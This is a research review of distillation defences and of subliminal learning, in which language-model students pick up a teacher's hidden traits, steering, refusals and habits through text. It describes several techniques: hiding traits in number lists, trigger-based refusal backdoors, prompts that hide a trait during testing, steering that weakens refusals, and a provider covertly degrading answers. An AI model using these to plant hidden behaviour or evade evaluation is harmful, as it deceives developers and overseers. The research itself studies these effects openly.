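Both methods nearly eliminate A, but the uniform bias also makes the unlikely token C much more common. In a real vocabulary, it would do the same for thousands of green tokens that make no sense in context, while the fingerprint adds almost nothing to them.

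The fingerprint also does less damage where one token is nearly certain, as in the middle of a calculation. Suppose a token that isn't green has a probability of 99% and a green token has the other 1%. The uniform bias raises the green token's probability to 60%, but the fingerprint raises it only to about 3.5%.

Xu and colleagues tested both methods with a two-token window on 7,473 school maths problems (GSM8K), 8,192 conversation prompts (OASST1) and 674 programming problems (MBPP). For maths and conversation, they used the same teacher and proxy as Savani and colleagues, and the student was either the proxy model or Llama-3.2-3B. They tested the students mainly on new text from the teacher rather than on the answers the students had trained on.

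At equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, the fingerprint lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. It also left a stronger trace at equal text quality on OASST1, measured by the probability the unmarked teacher assigned to the text, and on MBPP, measured by how many programs passed their tests.

The trace differs less between the two tests than the p-values do. The paper's formula for the p-values is $p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$, where $n$ is the number of positions tested, $g$ is the student's average green probability and $\gamma$ is the 0.5 expected by chance. If $n$ was the same in both tests, $g-\gamma$ was only about 1.4 times as large with the fingerprint.

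A provider would care more about how many students it could detect. Xu and colleagues trained 100 students with each kind of mark and 100 without one. With a threshold that produced no false alarms, they detected 55% of the fingerprinted students and 24% of those with the uniform watermark. These results are for the hardest case, where the tester had no access to the student's weights and the student wasn't the proxy model. But at these strengths, the teacher's accuracy fell to 67% with the fingerprint and 66% with the watermark.

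The choice of proxy matters. The fingerprint barely reduced the student's own accuracy on maths when the student was the proxy model. It was no better than the uniform bias when the student was a different model and the tester had the student's exact training text. The fingerprint's advantage on fresh text remained when the researchers used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. Both marks weakened as the researchers mixed in more unmarked text, and were barely detectable when the marked share was small.

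### Marking text with a habit

*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) does not change the sampler. It gives the teacher a hidden instruction to add a question about the user's purpose or technical setup after a complete answer. A student trained on these answers might learn to ask such questions without the instruction, and anyone who can chat with the student can check whether it does.

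The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers trained 63 students from three model families with LoRA, each on answers to about 3,000 prompts. In some training sets every answer came from the instructed teacher, and in others only a fixed fifth did. Another model then judged whether each answer showed the habit.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction on a fifth of the prompts | Instruction on every prompt |
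| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.2% | 17.9% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0% | 15.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.7% | 32.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.7% | 16.0% | 41.1% |

The middle column mostly fits the earlier argument that a student learns the average over anything it can't see. Nothing in a prompt showed whether it belonged to the marked fifth, so an ideal student would have about an 18% chance of asking a question after any prompt. Gemma and Qwen came close to this, but OLMo asked nearly twice as often, and the researchers can only guess why.

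In an earlier test with a teacher and a student from the same model family, the student ended 450 of its 452 answers with a question mark, compared with 23 for a student trained on unmarked answers.

The habit can also be giving advice. The researchers had the teacher include advice such as "In practice, this works best when…" in a fifth of its answers. Students then gave such advice in 7% to 12% of theirs, at least four times as often as students trained on unmarked text. This result is less certain because the judging model and human raters agreed less about advice than about questions.

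Twenty people, all lab members or invited participants, rated conversations with the marked and unmarked teacher. The average rating was 3.55 out of 5 without a mark and between 3.45 and 3.75 with one. The main statistical test could rule out only a difference of a full point, so a smaller loss of satisfaction is still possible.

A developer accused of distillation could argue that many chatbots end with a question anyway. The habit is also so visible that a developer could remove the questions before training. Yang and colleagues reworded the users' prompts, which reduced the teacher's own rate from 91% to 60%, but they didn't test students trained on reworded answers.

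### Which changes students picked up best

Students learned the conversational habit most easily. After training on about 3,000 answers, Gemma and OLMo showed it in most of their replies. The fingerprint took thousands of maths solutions to pass on, and even then it was detectable only with a statistical test over many positions. This fits the earlier point that a single consistent rule is easier to learn than a changing green list. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different teachers, students and measures.

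The amount of altered text seems to matter for methods meant to harm the student. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that students trained on rewritten reasoning fell to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, close to random guessing. Replacing 30 chosen tokens had little effect, which the paper suggests is because 30 were too few. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) nevertheless tries to change only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so that the rest stays coherent and the change is harder to notice.

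Savani, Xu, Yang and their colleagues fine-tuned students with about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the three studies tested pretraining. The two methods that use a proxy estimate the effect of a single small training step from the proxy's starting weights, but a real student takes many steps and usually starts from different weights. Antidistillation sampling also requires the provider to decide in advance which ability to protect.

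### What providers have deployed

No provider appears to have said publicly that it uses antidistillation sampling, antidistillation fingerprinting or a conversational mark like the one in *Asking Back*. Javaheri and colleagues consider antidistillation sampling impractical because settings that harm students usually harm the teacher too. But providers have changed their output in other ways to make it less useful to students.

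In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. It said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's output less useful for distillation without making it worse for customers. The Google Threat Intelligence Group has also reported a rise in distillation attempts. TechInformed reports that the group described real-time defences intended to degrade a student's performance, but doesn't explain how they work.

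The best-documented case of a provider choosing a distortion for its effect on students is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes two changes to what users see. The company shows a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text that Fable 5 writes between its uses of tools. These changes affect whole passages rather than the probabilities of individual tokens. Anthropic tested them by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. The defences reduced what the students gained in coding and cyberattack skills, but results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

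Evidence for more covert methods is weaker. Fortune (2026) reported that source code leaked from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in March 2026. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* describes a setting that adds descriptions of fake tools to the model's hidden instructions to spoil the data for competitors. The code quoted in locoremind's *Security Deep Dive* shows that this setting was off by default and Anthropic could switch it on remotely, so the leak doesn't establish how often the company used it.

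According to the podcast AI in 15 (2026), Fable 5's system card, the document published with the model, disclosed that Anthropic deliberately and silently made answers worse when it suspected distillation. The disclosed methods were changing the prompt, using steering vectors and lightly fine-tuning the model. The podcast also mentioned an apology from the company, but it gave no measurements of what students learned from the degraded answers.

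## Is steering learned from the text it produces?

A student can learn a steering vector from text that its steered teacher wrote, even if the text consists only of numbers. Whether the student then behaves differently depends on the model, the training method and the prompt, and researchers disagree about how much each matters. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student acquires its teacher's trait from text that has no visible connection to it.

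### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their best-known experiment, they gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to love owls and asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them, without the instruction. This student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than it had before fine-tuning. Training a control student on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction did not produce the same increase.

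*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the subliminal learning experiment with models that anyone can download, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in the original. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers of up to ten numbers at a temperature of 1, and each student trained on 10,000 of them with LoRA. The replication confirmed the general finding for animals in Qwen2.5-7B. The effect was larger for politicians. A student whose teacher had a hidden instruction to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

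A panda-loving teacher's lists of numbers are very hard to tell from ordinary ones. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this. Given one list of each kind, it would correctly identify the teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But 10,000 answers contain up to 100,000 numbers, and a student can learn a very small bias from that many examples, as it can with a watermark.

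The effect also appeared, though usually more weakly, when the teachers continued chess openings instead of generating numbers. Shorter numbers strengthened the effect, perhaps because the student sees each one more often. The researchers had expected lists of single digits to carry less of the preference than three-digit numbers, because single digits leave the teacher fewer choices.

### What a shared starting point guarantees

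Cloud and colleagues failed to pass a trait between models that started from different random weights. They also proved a theorem that suggests why a shared starting point would help, and a version of that theorem follows from the loss used earlier.

Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and that training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. On a given prompt, this changes the teacher's logits by $a = Jd$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The teacher's probabilities change from $p$ to $q$, and the student, which still has the probabilities $p$, trains towards $q$. Its first training step, of size $\eta$, moves its weights by $\eta J^{\top}(q-p)$. The inner product of this step with $d$ measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction:

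$$d\cdot \eta J^{\top}(q-p) = \eta\, a\cdot(q-p) \approx \eta\sum_v p(v)\,(a_v-\bar a)^2$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average change in the logits, weighted by $p$. The sum on the right is a variance, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if every token's logit changed by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. So if learning to love owls changed the teacher's number probabilities at all, the student's first step towards those probabilities also moves its weights partly in the direction that made the teacher love owls. This holds on average when the student trains on sampled numbers instead of the full probabilities. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and the sum is no longer a variance, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

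The guarantee covers only one small step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem does not ensure that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction at later steps. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives the student a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that the effect weakens when the student trains on far fewer outputs than the network has internal features.

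The theorem also does not cover the owl experiment, because it is about a teacher whose weights have changed, and a hidden instruction does not change the weights.

### A hidden instruction that works like a steering vector

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of subliminal learning from teachers with hidden instructions. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on number prompts with an instruction such as "You love cats" and again with a neutral one. They averaged the difference in its activations just before the answer to get a teacher vector. To get a student vector, they measured how fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations on the same prompts.

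The two vectors became more alike throughout training, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For students trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1. To test whether the vectors caused the change in behaviour, the researchers added or removed each one.

| Vector | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's | Steer the teacher with the vector and omit the instruction | Students trained on the numbers still acquired the preference |
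| Teacher's | Keep the instruction but remove the vector while the teacher writes | Nearly all of the effect on students disappeared |
| Student's | Add the vector to the original model, without fine-tuning | The model named the animal more often |
| Student's | Undo the shift along the vector in the fine-tuned student | Over half of the change in behaviour disappeared |

These tests support the claim that a single direction accounts for most of the effect. It may not account for all of it, because part of the cat preference remained in the last test, and adding the student's vector to the original Qwen model didn't fully reproduce the preference.

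The explanation also predicts which traits a student will acquire. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen directly towards each of 16 animals and measured how often it named the animal. They compared this with how often a student named the animal after training on numbers, and found a correlation of 0.75. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either. Some students acquired broader traits than a favourite animal. One student, trained only on numbers from a teacher instructed to be a pirate, introduced itself as a rum-drinking sea captain.

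In another experiment, the researchers steered the teacher from the start, using some vectors that represented recognisable traits, such as happiness or Shakespearean language, and others that were random. The student learned all of them, in that its activations shifted the way the teacher's had and it became better at predicting steered text. But its ordinary answers changed visibly only if the vector also had a clear effect on the teacher's ordinary answers. This can happen with a pirate vector, but a random one leaves only a hidden trace, like a watermark.

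The calculation behind the theorem may explain why even random vectors can be learned. Let $d$ be the steering vector and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations instead of the weights. The inner product is again a variance, so training on the steered text pushes the student's activations partly in the vector's direction, whether or not the vector means anything. Blank and colleagues measured a small but consistent push of this kind on the cat numbers.

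Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the link between cats and numbers is mostly an accident of each model's weights. A link based on meaning might instead lead a cat-loving teacher to write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful associations, but the change in students' preferences became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that this doesn't prove that accidental links carry the trait in an ordinary model.

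Accidental links would help explain why traits pass more easily between copies of one model. Blank and colleagues found that steering Qwen towards a trait helped it predict numbers that Qwen had written with that trait. Steering another model, OLMo-3-7B, towards the same traits made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

### Steering the teacher directly

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) steered the teacher with a vector instead of a hidden instruction. They first trained the vector to make the teacher as likely as possible to give a chosen answer, such as "owl", when asked for its favourite animal. They then added the vector to the teacher's activations in a range of layers while the teacher wrote lists of numbers, using the greatest strength at which it still did the task properly.

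In four models (Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini), students named the chosen animal more often after training on these numbers. Hidden instructions had a meaningful effect only in Qwen. Steering could also pass on whole sentences, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". The probability students gave these sentences rose after training but was still low.

This comparison gives steering an advantage over the hidden instruction, because Morgulis and Hewitt trained the vector on the same questions they later used to test the students. Steering's stronger transfer may simply reflect a stronger effect on the teacher. Hadley and Gultepe used simpler vectors, made by comparing a model's activations on questions about different animals. Steering passed on the animal preference slightly better than a hidden instruction did in Gemma, but the hidden instruction worked far better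 in Llama, where its students named the target animal nearly every time.

Morgulis and Hewitt varied the layer at which the steering began and measured where the student's activations shifted towards the vector. The largest shift moved with the steered layers. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student's activations generally shifted the other way. A student could come to like owls through changes in any layer, so the match between the steered layers and the shifted ones suggests that the student learned something close to the steering itself.

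They could also recover the vector from the text. They froze a copy of the original model and trained a single added vector to predict the steered numbers. The trained vector had a high cosine similarity to the one used for steering. When they steered the model with it on neutral prompts, another model could describe the hidden preference from the answers. This method requires access to the model's weights, so someone with only the text couldn't use it.

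Hadley and Gultepe reported that such recovery works for text from a steered teacher but not for text from a teacher prompted with a hidden instruction. A single vector trained on numbers from the steered teacher changed the model's favourite animal even more than LoRA training did. A vector trained on the prompted teacher's numbers had no reliable effect, although ordinary students did acquire the preference from them. Internally, the steered teacher's students also had a sharp peak of similarity to the steering vector at the layer where it had acted, which the prompted teacher's students lacked.

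This seems to contradict the finding that a hidden instruction works like a steering vector, but the two studies used different tests. Blank and colleagues compared the student with the shift that the instruction caused in the teacher. Hadley and Gultepe compared it with a vector derived from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", which may point in another direction. They also tried to train a vector, which avoids this problem, but they allowed only one vector at one layer, and an instruction changes the activations in every layer. The only model both studies used was Llama 3.1 8B, and Blank and colleagues ran most of their tests of the two vectors on other models.

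All three studies found that students learn the vector from a steered teacher's text. It is less certain how well a single vector describes what a student learns from a hidden instruction, and the answer may differ between models.

### The teacher's temperature

A provider that steers a model also chooses a temperature, and the two can interact. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the temperature at which the teacher wrote its numbers. The preference for cats passed to students best at a temperature of 0, where the teacher always writes its most likely number, while the preference for eagles passed better at higher temperatures.

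Their explanation builds on earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that most of the effect comes from a small number of positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the original model writes a 7 at one position 40% of the time, the cat-loving teacher writes it 60% of the time, and both otherwise write an 8. The difference is 20 percentage points. At a temperature of 0, the teacher always writes 7 and the original model never does, so the difference grows to 100 percentage points.

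Now suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for the original model and 0.8 for the teacher. The difference at a temperature of 1 is again 20 points. But at a temperature of 0, both models always write 7, and the student has nothing to learn from that position. A low temperature can therefore strengthen or hide the effect of steering, depending on the original model's probabilities. Nief and colleagues suggest this as a hypothesis and didn't test it directly.

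### LoRA, full fine-tuning and optimisers

The most disputed claim by Nief and colleagues concerns how the effect depends on the training method. They trained students with LoRA at different ranks, where the rank is the width of the thin matrices that LoRA adds. The effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. Students of a teacher model that favored cats answered "cat" 19% of the time at rank 4, 39% at rank 8 and 1% at rank 128, compared with 9.5% for the original model. Other animals peaked at other ranks. Full fine-tuning had no effect. Blank and colleagues also found no change in preferences after full fine-tuning in three models, and a weaker and less consistent trace of the steering vector.

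If subliminal learning occurred only with LoRA, it would matter less to companies that train all of a model's weights. Feng (2026) tested whether it does in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, using the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, but changing two other things. The first was the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate at every rank, but in their setup lower ranks need a higher one. With the best rate for each rank, the inverted U disappeared, and subliminal learning worked well at low ranks. There was still no effect at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning when training used 10,000 examples.

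The second was the amount of data. With 250,000 examples, students acquired the preference at every LoRA rank tested, from 2 to 256. Full fine-tuning came close to the LoRA results only as Feng increased the number of examples towards one million. The number of different examples also mattered. At high ranks, training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples worked less well than training twice on 25,800.

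Sampling can also hide the effect during testing. In one of these full fine-tuning runs, the student almost never answered "cat" during the first thousand training steps, although its probability of answering "cat" was rising steadily. The test truncated sampling at a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20, so "cat" couldn't appear until it was likely enough to pass the cut-off. Other studies that count only sampled answers could miss a preference in the same way.

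Feng also found a flaw in the numbers that Blank and colleagues released. Every request used the same random seed, a practice Liu and Han had linked to sudden collapse. The first numbers in the answers were about as varied as a random choice among 100 numbers, instead of nearly 800. But students also picked up the preference from Feng's own data, which was generated without a shared seed, so the flaw can't be the cause of subliminal learning.

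LoRA was not necessary in other experiments either. Morgulis and Hewitt got the effect with full fine-tuning and a steered teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

The dispute over optimisers has had a similar outcome. An optimiser turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while adaptive optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight. Blank and colleagues found that students trained with SGD predicted the numbers about as well but didn't acquire the preference. They traced this to a small fraction of the LoRA weights with very large gradients, which drowned out the weak push towards the steering vector. The effect appeared even with those weights frozen, as long as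 the other weights took suitably scaled steps.

But Nief and colleagues found about the same effect with SGD as with an adaptive optimiser. Blank and colleagues tried their settings and couldn't reproduce this result. Morgulis and Hewitt produced the effect with SGD after searching for suitable settings, and Tang and colleagues did so with a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. LoRA and adaptive optimisers make subliminal learning easier to produce with little data, but it can occur without either.

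### The words around the training text

Chatbots usually have a system prompt, even if it only states the model's name. Nief and colleagues found that a student may show the trait only if this prompt is the same in training and testing. They trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using one of three system prompts: Qwen's default, the default with Qwen's name replaced by ChatGPT's, or an empty prompt. The table shows how often the students answered "wolf" at a LoRA rank of 32. The rate before training was 8.9%.

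| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The test prompt affects the answer even when it differs from the training prompt, so the fairest comparison is within each column. When tested with the ChatGPT prompt, for example, students said "wolf" 96% of the time if they were trained with that prompt and about 19% of the time if they were trained with another. When the test prompt was empty, matching it in training made little difference. In that test, a student trained with Qwen's prompt answered "wolf" about as often as one trained with ChatGPT's, so it showed no sign of the preference.

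Using the same prompt in training and testing didn't always produce the effect. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, student models didn't learn to prefer owls or cats at any rank.

The preference seems to depend on particular words in the prompt. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect when they switched the LoRA weights on only while the student processed the word "Qwen". When they switched the weights on everywhere except at that word, little of the effect remained. The position of the words matters less, since in the owl experiment, students trained with Qwen's system prompt showed a stronger preference when the researchers moved the prompt's text to the start of the user's message.

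A developer could therefore test a student with one prompt, see nothing unusual, and release it with another that brings out the trait. The trait can also never appear in use, if it shows up only with a prompt that nobody uses after training.

Some students acquired a preference with an empty system prompt, but the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues also removed the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. That would make subliminal learning unlikely in training on plain text. However, the result may not apply to every model, since Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning in base models, which have had no chat training and don't normally use system prompts.

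### When the student starts from different weights

Tang and colleagues also tested how much history the teacher and student need to share. They mainly used models with up to about a billion parameters, whose developers had trained several versions with different starting weights or training data. Some Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights did not, so the researchers trained replacements.

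The study includes two kinds of training. The results below are for students trained only on numbers that the teacher wrote, without its probabilities, because published text doesn't come with those. The middle column shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 6% of students in this group. The last column shows the typical gain within the group.

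| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in these students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia: different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
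| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, even when students train only on text. But the effect was usually much weaker without one, and most students whose teacher was a different model didn't beat all the controls. A few gained far more than the median, by up to 61 points. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the students had become worse at ordinary language, but OLMo students didn't have this problem.

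The other kind of training was on-policy distillation, in which the students wrote continuations of web text and learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities included an unusually high one for "bear", even where the text never mentioned bears. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the effect, and almost none of it passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. These results are weak evidence about what a student could learn from the teacher's text.

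*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan can pass between model families through ordinary-looking text. But word choice in prose can hint at an opinion, and different models could learn from the same hints. Lists of numbers are therefore a stricter test of whether hidden patterns can pass between models.

A provider's steering is most likely to transfer when the provider fine-tunes a copy of its own model on that model's steered answers. A competitor usually starts from different weights. It could still learn whatever readers can see in the answers, but the experiments with numbers suggest it would learn much less of the hidden pattern.

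### What survives the disputes

Some models learn steering from the text it produces, but not all do. Van der Weijden and colleagues gave three models the same training and found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma-3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. Even in Qwen, students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than control students did.

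A model can also look immune in one study and not in another. Nief and colleagues found almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but Hadley and Gultepe found that its students nearly always chose the target animal. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and adjusted the training settings for this model. Either difference could explain the contradiction, but nobody has tested them separately.

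*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) provides the best evidence that the student's training is often the limiting factor. The researchers tried to recover the teacher's hidden instruction from the numbers it generated. By the cross-entropy argument, no other instruction should predict an unlimited supply of the teacher's answers better than the one the teacher was given. They replaced the system prompt with 128 vectors and optimized these to predict the numbers. Then they prompted the model to put its system prompt into words, and searched for the wording that best predicted the numbers. For Qwen, the resulting instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

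The method also worked on text from models whose students had shown almost no change, including Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Hu and colleagues then made the students' training more like learning a new system prompt. In one version, they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the prompt in both training and testing. In another, they trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors at the start of the network. Both changes led the Llama students to show the hidden preference.

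A student that behaves normally is therefore weak evidence that its training text had no hidden pattern, because the same text could have a visible effect after different training. Hu and colleagues didn't test Ministral, so it isn't clear whether Ministral teachers left no usable pattern in their numbers or left one that the students didn't learn.

Tests can also fail because they measure the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals and cities, among other things, and measured how much students' probabilities rose for 30 possible answers. In 75% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald raised its student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". Some of these students had learned from the teacher's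 probabilities instead of its text, but the pattern appeared with both methods. A developer who knows how a provider steered its model could still miss the effect by testing only for the intended trait.

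## Are refusals and verbal habits inherited?

Students readily copy refusals and turns of phrase that appear in their training text. In one experiment, ten refusals among about a thousand examples made a student refuse nearly every question on the same subject. A teacher's tendency to refuse passes on less reliably when the training text contains no refusals, and training on harmless answers often makes a student refuse less. Verbal habits can be counted easily, but they are hard to trace to a particular teacher because models from different companies share many of them.

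### Written refusals and missing answers

A chatbot may refuse a question because the model learned to refuse during training, because the model was given a hidden instruction to avoid the subject, or because a separate filter withheld or replaced its answer. Suppose a service declines 200 of 1,000 questions about some subject, and someone collects the results as training text.

| Source of the refusals | What the collector gets | Refusals in the training text |
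| --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher's weights | 800 answers and 200 written refusals | 20% |
| A hidden instruction | 800 answers and 200 written refusals | 20% |
| A filter that withholds answers | 800 answers | None |
| A filter that substitutes another model's answers | 1,000 answers, 200 of them in another model's style | None, unless the other model refuses |

In the first two cases, an ideal student learns to refuse as often as the teacher did, and on the same kinds of question if it can tell them apart. In the third case, it never sees a refusal. The loss depends only on answered questions, so the student's response to the others depends on its earlier training and on what it generalises from similar questions. If the teacher answered those similar questions helpfully, the student will probably also answer the ones the filter blocked.

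Some filters show a stock apology instead of an answer. If the collector saves that apology as the model's reply, it becomes a refusal in the training text, and it is easy to learn because the wording never changes.

Refusals can be only a small part of what a service withholds. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on 646 politically sensitive topics through the company's own service. Only 12 produced an error or an empty reply, but the paper found substantial evidence that R1 left sensitive content out of its other answers. A model trained on those answers could learn the omissions without seeing a refusal.

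Developers have also created such gaps on purpose. In 2023, hobbyists who trained models on ChatGPT's answers often deleted replies containing phrases such as "as an AI language model". This removed examples of refusals from the training text, but it couldn't remove any tendency to refuse that the student model already had.

### What early imitation models copied

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit for an imitator.

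| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The students learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. On a test of factual questions, the larger LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

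More training on ChatGPT's answers also made the students' text less toxic, which Gudibande and colleagues attribute to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT does. But they didn't count refusals, and a student could lower its toxicity score just by adopting a politer tone, so this is weak evidence that the students learned when to refuse.

### Political refusals in DeepSeek-R1's students

R1 gives a better test because anyone can download its weights. It refuses politically sensitive questions about China even when it runs on a private computer without the company's filter, so these refusals must come from the weights.

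In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three models from other companies did not treat as harmful. R1 answered about 97% of them with a stock statement favourable to China and explicitly refused the rest. DeepSeek had also released six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama and distilled from R1 with about 800,000 examples. These models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the same prompts.

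The most likely reason is that the 800,000 examples contained very few censored answers. To test whether a student could learn the censorship, the researchers added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. With ten added answers, the student censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with thirty, 95.5%. When all ten answers used the same refusal sentence, the rate was 98.5%.

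As the researchers added more answers about Taiwan to the training data, the student also censored more questions about other sensitive Chinese topics. It more often answered science questions without reasoning first, as R1 does when it censors. Its scores on maths and science tests changed little, so a developer who checked only those could miss these effects.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports a censorship rate of 12 in 646 for R1. It cites a study that found a far higher rate in the distilled Qwen models, and suggests that the distilled versions may have stricter moderation. The studies may instead have counted different things, since errors and empty replies are a much narrower category than stock answers. A student can also have political refusals that it did not inherit from R1. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1,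 like R1, refuses some political prompts that show little harmful intent.

Further training can also remove refusals like these. Perplexity AI retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering roughly 300 censored topics. The resulting model, R1-1776, censored none of the 10,030 prompts.

### Refusals that the teacher didn't write

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether students learn to refuse from text that contains no refusals. They trained teachers to refuse whenever a prompt contained a trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers then answered 3,000 ordinary questions. One group of students trained on these answers, and another on the teachers' probabilities for the same questions. The table shows how often each student refused when the prompt contained the most effective trigger, a combination of three common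 words. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of the time.

| Student | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teacher's probabilities can show a slightly raised chance of refusing even when the teacher answers. Across all four triggers, students trained on text refused 1.7% of the time, slightly less than the 2.2% for untrained models. The researchers ran most settings only once, but the difference between training on probabilities and training on text is far too large to be noise. It suggests that training on published text is a poor way to pass on a refusal that the teacher gives only to rare prompts.

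A change that affects all of a teacher's answers is more likely to pass to the student. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered two models to refuse less and had them answer up to 1,000 harmless questions. They then trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with.

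| Steering strength | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Its student | Llama-2-7B teacher | Its student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
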